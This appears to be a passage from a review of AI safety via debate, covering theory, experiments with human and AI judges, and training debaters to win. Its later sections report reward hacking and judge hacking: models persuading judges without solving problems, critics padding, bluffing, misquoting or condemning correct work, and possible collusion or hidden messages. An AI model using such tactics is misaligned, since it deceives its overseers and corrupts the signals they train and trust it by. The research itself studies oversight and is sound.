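An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, all necessary and one false, with neither debater knowing which one is false. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice can't gain by pointing out an inconsistency. She could pick a subclaim and bet that 90% is too low, but she would gain 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and lose 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

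An honest Alice, by contrast, knows that her subclaims are true. If Bob's probabilities for them are too low, she bets that they are and follows the subclaim whose probability is furthest off. Eventually, either Bob has to raise that probability and loses money for inconsistency, or the human judge contradicts him. The stakes rise so that this final win outweighs her earlier losses.

### Why the argument has to be stable

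This works for an honest Alice only if Bob can't deny a true conclusion by slightly doubting every subclaim. Suppose her correct argument has 1,000 subclaims, all of them necessary. Bob can give each a 99.9% chance of being true, which is almost right, and still maintain that exactly one is false and the conclusion fails. Alice can gain only 0.001 by picking any one subclaim, so the payoffs barely distinguish her sound argument from an obfuscated one.

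Alice does better with a conclusion that rests on a majority of studies. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, Bob can deny that most studies support the drug only by claiming that at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. His probabilities for those 40 studies can then average no more than 75%, so Alice can gain at least 0.25 by choosing the one he doubts most.

The theorem expresses this difference as a number, *ρ*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong,

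chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

For the drug studies, *ρ* is 4, because errors with a one-in-four chance can overturn the majority with certainty. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 1,000.

The theorem has two halves. Suppose the debate lasts *d* rounds, and Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable way of splitting the question. Then on nearly all questions she can expect to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. The second half protects the judge from a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob with a limited amount of extra computation who keeps her average earnings to at most

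(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + a small error

So if Alice is right only 60% of the time, she can expect little more than 60% of the reward that honesty guarantees, and training her to maximise reward should push her towards correct answers. This half of the proof doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument for a false answer still fails.

Unstable arguments for true answers also fail. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a program that checks proofs and using debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. That division seems reasonable, although many practical arguments mix the two kinds of claim. A safety case for a bridge, for instance, combines long calculations with judgements about materials and traffic.

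Bob's extra work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on the questions for which people would want a debate. Training would have to find such a Bob another way, and he would have to keep adapting to Alice. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a false answer on a particular one.

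The protocol doesn't correct mistakes that people make consistently. If most raters would wrongly approve of a flawed study, the last round counts approval as the correct answer, and an Alice who predicts their mistake will earn more than one who contradicts it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention that debaters might hide information in the wording of subclaims. They refer to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) for a broader case that combines theory with experiments, and add that it still has many gaps.

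### How many human judgements a debate needs

Two papers from 2026 examine how much work debate leaves for the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the fewest bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly.

A computation can be represented as a network of simple logical operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the result of that operation and its two inputs. For a network of *s* operations, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for about a million. More generally, if an efficient debate can settle a question, the judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only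 with the logarithm of the question's length. No method could do much better if the answer depends on every part of the question.

These figures assume, as in the 2018 paper, that the debaters are all-powerful and the judge never errs. They show that human time need not be the limiting factor if Bob can find the mistake. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob can't name the faulty operation, so it doesn't help that the judge would need to read only 13 bits.

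In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much work debaters with limited computing power must do. Their protocol is simpler than prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

In one example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim. If most papers don't, at least a quarter of those she counts as supporting it don't actually support it, because she has inflated a share of at most half to two thirds. Bob can check one of them at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore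 let him object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses even if her count is right.

To catch Alice defending a false claim through several rounds, Bob needs to pick a false subclaim in each one. With a stability number of 4 and five rounds, his chance of doing this is at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,100 separate debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. By comparison, if each claim splits into 99 others, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

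This protocol handles the same kinds of question as prover-estimator debate, but with stronger guarantees. It protects the judge on each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that any protocol whose only information about human judgement comes from asking for individual judgements needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* of them to find the flaw. Their protocol uses about that many, so there is little room for improvement. They call the protocol *instance-optimal* because the limit applies to each question separately, not just to the hardest ones. To do better, researchers would have to know something about the pattern of people's judgements, such as that similar questions have related answers.

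An opponent may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the judge, with a feasible amount of work for both. According to Li and colleagues, recent work of this kind requires either a computation that tolerates errors in a small share of the human judgements or judgements that follow a simple algebraic pattern. People's opinions about flawed studies are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so a single AI would probably need much the same robustness to error as Alice does when she faces Bob.

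## What experiments with debates and judges have found

The proofs assume debaters who play perfectly and a judge who never errs, so they can't show how debate works with real debaters and judges. To test this, researchers typically choose questions whose answers they know, have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and ask a less capable judge to pick. The earliest studies relied mainly on people as debaters, and later ones used language models, usually told to argue for a particular side. In the experiments below, researchers did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

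A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. One baseline is the same judge's accuracy without help. The other is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles how people use AI, since they usually have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

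Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat. If a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate, then debate beats consultancy by ten points without improving the judge's accuracy.

### Hiding the evidence from the judge

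The early experiments mostly used questions about long reading passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in their human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the passage can show the judge that evidence.

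Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between strong models also helped weaker AI judges, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Human judges in that study answered correctly up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

Hiding the passage from the judge made debate look better than it might be in other settings. If the answer depends on one sentence in a long story, the honest debater can win by quoting it. When software confirms that quotations are genuine, the debate matches the economists' case of two rivals disclosing evidence that neither can fake. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's lead shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the lead came from debaters finding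 evidence rather than from the judge evaluating arguments better.

Someone supervising a very capable AI may have every line of a program in front of them and still not see why it fails. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore consider missing information a poor substitute for a real gap in ability.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and images, where debate's lead over consultancy was smaller. When judges had the same information as the debaters, those who read a debate weren't consistently more accurate than those who answered the question on their own. Debate could even make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model as them.

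### People judging unfamiliar facts

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The researchers gave neither side a hidden text.

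The study had 507 participants in five conditions. They chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the basic debate condition, they then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read one (p = .028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that chance could easily explain, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

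The two groups started at different levels, and with so few people, the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Their changes of mind are more informative, and here debate favoured the truth while consultancy was about neutral. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, 41% of wrong answers and 44% of right ones changed.

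A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would still reward the wrong debater in more than four cases out of ten. Keeping only the verdicts that people are confident in can improve accuracy. In a larger sample that also included people from another debate condition, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. However, people were that confident in only 28% of verdicts, so this filter would discard most of them.

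The rules of this debate may also have made lying harder. Each debater had to argue from a broad claim about the technology. The one defending the false statement about American policy had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which its opponent could challenge by mentioning Concorde. Carro and colleagues added the rule to stop the debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and misled the judge only about the policy. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them.

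Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same technology. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), so the result doesn't establish the paper's claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. A larger study would be needed to tell whether these people had learned something about the technology or were lucky.

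### Judges who already have a view

Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among participants who began with the false broad claim about the technology, and from 62% to 70% among those who began with the true one. Neither change was significant on its own. Those who began with the false claim seem to have improved more, perhaps because they had more room to improve, but they were still wrong more often than right.

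The 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues was about COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. In it, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides with citations to scientific sources, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

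| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which measure debate's lead over consultancy. The lead among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate compared with their own first answers. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultants could mislead them so badly. When these judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were right.

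Sceptics and non-sceptics were almost equally accurate about these particular claims at the start, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems about whether debate can correct a strong false belief.

Debate favored truth among judges who were unsure. Those with at most 40% confidence in their first answer corrected 62% of wrong answers and abandoned 12% of right ones after a debate. After consultancy, they corrected 54% and abandoned 41%. Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage for a lone adviser when people were about as unsure as these judges. An informed opponent may be able to check claims that such people can't check themselves.

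Debate corrected 33% of the wrong answers that people gave with at least 70% confidence, compared with 42% for consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance. But debate turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, 13% compared with 27% for consultancy.

People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no information who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

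### When the judge is an AI

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a developer training a model on millions of debates would need AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight other models to judge. The last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect, corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | p |
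|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after consultancy than after debate, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

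These judges already knew most of the answers before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 switched to the right answer in 5 of the 28 cases where it had been wrong (18%) and to the wrong one in 17 of the 162 where it had been right (10%). Its wrong answers were more likely to change than its right ones, but it started with so many more right answers that its accuracy fell. At those rates, debate would help only a judge who was right less than about 63% of the time beforehand. Cross-examination could make good witnesses less accurate for the same reason. GPT-5.2 avoided this problem because it corrected 13 of its 30 errors and gave up only 2 of its 168 right answers.

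The three small models strongly preferred whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference in a version of the experiment that allowed a comparison. Presenting each debate in both orders cancels out the bias on average, but it doesn't make the small models follow the argument.

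The researchers also tried giving AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the instructions. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when it had a false belief (from 13% to 8%) and slightly more accurate when it had a true one (from 91% to 93%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first of these instructions. Rahman's team found that AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. By contrast, the models that Carro's team gave beliefs to were about as accurate as humans.

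### How large a gap in ability debate can bridge

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat, but not too much, weaker than the debaters. This fits Kenton's results and the losses among both Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models. It fits the human results less well, since people presumably had the largest disadvantage and still gained. The kind of gap probably matters more than its size. Most participants didn't know whether anyone had printed an organ, but they could understand a debater who told them. The small models seem to have had more of the facts than the participants did, but less ability to weigh two arguments against each other.

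Jiang and colleagues tested three sets of expert-level questions where telling the judge isn't enough. The judge was weaker than the models advising it. After a standard debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance if one of the two answers is always right, as the paper's formal model mostly assumes.

Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models tried to resolve their disagreement together. In each round, the models identified the premise or step they disagreed about and reconsidered it, and each either kept its answer or adopted the other's. If they agreed, the judge only had to accept their answer. Otherwise, the judge had a narrower dispute to settle. The gain was largest when the judge was much weaker than the models.

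This method relies on honest advisers. The paper's theoretical argument for it requires the models' confidence to match how often they are right. Jiang's team accepts that a dishonest model could defeat the method as easily as it could defeat a debate. Two models that wanted to deceive the judge could agree on a falsehood in the first round. Irving and colleagues designed debate for cases where the supervisor can't assume that either model is trying to help, so cooperation solves a different problem.

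### A critic who knows better than the judge

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see everything and no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only the proposer. In the debate condition, it also heard a critic, a second copy of the strong model that read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree.

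The researchers didn't score judges by simple accuracy, because a judge who approved everything would be right 70% of the time if 70% of the solutions were right. They used a measure called F1, which they calculated separately for right and wrong solutions and then averaged. For wrong solutions, let *R* be the share of them that the judge rejects and *P* the share of its rejections that are justified. Then

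F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The judge who approves everything gets zero for wrong solutions and an average of only 0.41.

Debate raised this average in three of the five pairs of models tested. The gains were 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, and 14.0 with the larger of two Qwen3.5 models debating and the smaller judging. The Qwen3.5 gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, both well within the range expected from chance.

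Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. Judges rejected right solutions about equally often after both. In training, approving a wrong answer is probably the worse mistake, because it rewards the model for flawed work, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so its opinion added little, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% when it also heard a critic.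 With a critic, it tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. It wasn't enough for the debaters to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed. A developer could compare the critic's and judge's checking ability before relying on debate, as long as some of the questions have known answers. But the rule is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs and the successful ones were also the most capable.

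Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. In theory, rounds of reply let a debate narrow a huge argument down to one checkable step, but these solutions were perhaps short enough for a good critic to go straight to the mistake. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic helped not only by adding text or computing time.

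The critic could win by agreeing with a correct solution, so it had no reason to invent objections. These experiments show that a well-informed second opinion helps a weak judge who checks it. They don't test whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because no debater had to lie.

### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

In most debate experiments, one model has to defend an answer it would normally reject. If models argue less well for things they don't believe, the honest side will win more often for a reason that has little to do with the evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed right answer. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model gave it most often in five attempts and kept to it when the question was reworded.

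Four models debated each other, and a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. All four won more often when arguing for their own beliefs. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever model argued for it, so its opinion probably decided many of them. If the debaters tended to share that opinion, they would have won more often with their own beliefs even if they argued equally well for both sides.

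A separate comparison supports this explanation. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments written by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It generally rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and these also cited more evidence. So the models don't seem to have argued badly for positions they rejected.

When the debaters could choose a side, they also often defended the judge's view over their own belief if the researchers had described a judge who would disagree with them. Letting debaters choose what to argue for, as Irving and colleagues proposed, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will choose what they believe.

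### Panels of judges

Several judges could do better than one, since one judge's errors may be random. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing data, and the participants never met.

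In another condition, small groups discussed the question in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate. This did not help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose. People working on Levesque's puzzle had learned a great deal from each other, but they could check the reasoning themselves, while nobody in this chat could demonstrate what American aviation policy had been.

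Discussion among AI judges sometimes did harm. The researchers formed panels of three or seven judges, whose instructions gave some a true belief about the subject and the others a false one. In panels of three made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. The judges seem to have followed the majority more than the arguments.

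Correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones in these uniform panels, 25.8% of the time versus 17.7% with three judges and 16.5% versus 8.6% with seven. Carro's team suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive in this setting, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In panels that mixed five different models, incorrect minorities gave way more often. With seven judges, they did so 27.8% of the time, versus 11.1% for correct minorities.

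Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of uniform panels. The judges in the mixed panels were different models and were also instructed to take on different demographic identities, so it isn't clear which difference helped. Adding judges did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any kind of panel.

Forcing uniform panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, 4% of the panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which may account for much of the drop.

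### Tricks of presentation

An opponent can answer a false claim, but it is less clear how to answer a confident manner or an impressive vocabulary. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote the true side's speeches in some debates and the false side's in others, adding needless length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's later impressions.

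Across 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, so a debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate the effect of a typical rewrite, because the experiment used only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

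Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the experiment used only four mystery stories. The true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference could mean that the second pair was harder. In the 2025 experiments on moral questions, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings of models when the debaters took turns. Having the debaters write their speeches simultaneously and showing the judge both orders removes this advantage.

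Judges who noticed a trick were less likely to fall for it, but most didn't notice. The 88 who correctly identified which side was using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. Those who cited physical evidence may just have been more careful readers, since the researchers didn't tell anyone what to look for.

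## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Training debaters on the judge's verdicts is a harder test of debate than any experiment with untrained debaters. Training makes a model do more of whatever earned it a high score. If the judge tends to approve both true answers and impressive-looking ones, looking impressive may be easier to learn than giving true answers. A method can therefore favour truth when debaters are untrained and stop doing so once they have adapted to the judge.

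Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gets 70 problems out of 100 right, and that a judge approves 63 of its right answers and 6 of its 30 wrong ones. Then 91% of the approved answers are right. The model is then trained with approval as the reward, and it learns to write more convincing wrong answers without solving any more problems. The judge still approves 63 right answers but now approves 24 wrong ones. The share of answers approved has risen from 69% to 87%, but only 72% of the approved answers are right. The likelihood ratio of approval, which is how many times as likely the judge is to approve a right answer as a wrong one, has fallen from 4.5 to 1.1.

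*Judge hacking* is winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on human approval, a standard way to train chatbots, can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. AI judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that it is unsafe to train a model on its own verdicts without reference answers, because those verdicts don't reliably track correctness.

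An opponent might prevent this by pointing out what the judge has missed. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by imitating training rather than training a model. They generated up to 20 answers to each of ten programming problems and selected the ones that did best with the judge. When the judge saw only the answer, this selection raised the model's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect, and letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most successful critiques added only small gains that were not statistically significant.

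Debate training had an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself about reading passages, and judges became more accurate. But each debater had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The experiment therefore showed that trained advocates can inform a judge, but it did not show that training makes a model's own answers more truthful, as Irving and colleagues had hoped it would.

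### Adding a critic to the training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that hope at Google DeepMind. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As Alice, the generator, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, the critic, it wrote a short critique of her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge was frozen, meaning it didn't learn during training.

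The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Each debater could therefore gain only at the other's expense.

For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob, and trained her with an answer key instead of a judge. They chose mathematics because the answer key let them measure the judge's errors, though in practice a developer would use debate where no key exists. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

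To measure the judge's quality, Kenton's team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of mistake. If the judge approves *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the invented example above, the judge's score falls from 0.69 to 0.14.

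When Alice trained without a critic, her reward similarly kept rising while the judge's score fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to write passages that influenced the judge but had nothing to do with the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as the critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

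Alice's accuracy on the test problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth.

A gain of two points is small, and the paper's 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They put more weight on the accuracy lasting, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. However, they ran debate at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the delay before the judge's performance declined.

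Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the mathematical skill learned from the answer key carried over less well to new problems, but the ability to convince the judge suffered much less. This suggests that reward hacking is so persistent because exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some.

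### What the critic learned

Bob's standard instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticises only errors that matter. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. He behaved the same way when told instead to make the strongest case against Alice. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be accurate had made GPT-4o much less persuasive in arguing for false theories, but nobody was rewarding that model for persuasion. Such an instruction may stop working when training rewards the opposite.

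Training could also override a bad instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started very low but peaked at about the usual level, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a harmful habit a model has learned may be harder to remove than one it has been told to adopt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They say he may even lie, because his job is to make it hard for a flawed first answer from Alice to succeed in training, and users will only ever see that first answer. They concede that Bob fell short of this ideal in practice. He pointed out mistakes and skipped steps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems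 and used emphatic language that added nothing to his case.

The good results also depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long arguments, and Bob had learned to exploit this. The main experiments therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

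A word limit curbs padding, which is a neutral method of persuasion, but nobody has yet found a limit that does this without also cutting some good arguments. If Alice's mistake is subtle, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain it to a weaker judge. In Alexander's similar example of politicians' pay, the better argument takes a paragraph and the worse one takes a line.

Even a critic who knows the truth may struggle to convince a judge of it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob against a fixed Alice. He learned to classify her answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

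The rules may have made Bob's task harder. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. So even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might have had to work out the answer itself. In the theory of debate, by contrast, the judge can settle the question by checking only the disputed step.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

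As models improve, the gap between debaters and judges may widen. Elasky and colleagues report that in a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

Kenton's team widened the gap by weakening the judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Alice then learned to hack it faster when she trained alone. Adding Bob improved both the judge's score and Alice's accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him improved them further. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge without it. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose performance Bob's critique had already maintained.

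In Elasky's experiments with untrained critics, replies hardly ever changed a verdict. A trained critic gives Alice more to answer. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, sometimes attributing to Alice words she hadn't written, and only she could object. Alice also became more emphatic and accusatory in her replies, but the judge still went back to examining the mathematics.

### When the critic condemns everything

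In *Research Update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar game and got a less reassuring result. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem and a critic attacked the solution. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either another copy or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

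The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers, as expected. But in the longer debates, the small judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, even the correct ones. The stronger judge's verdicts also became less accurate, but more slowly and less severely.

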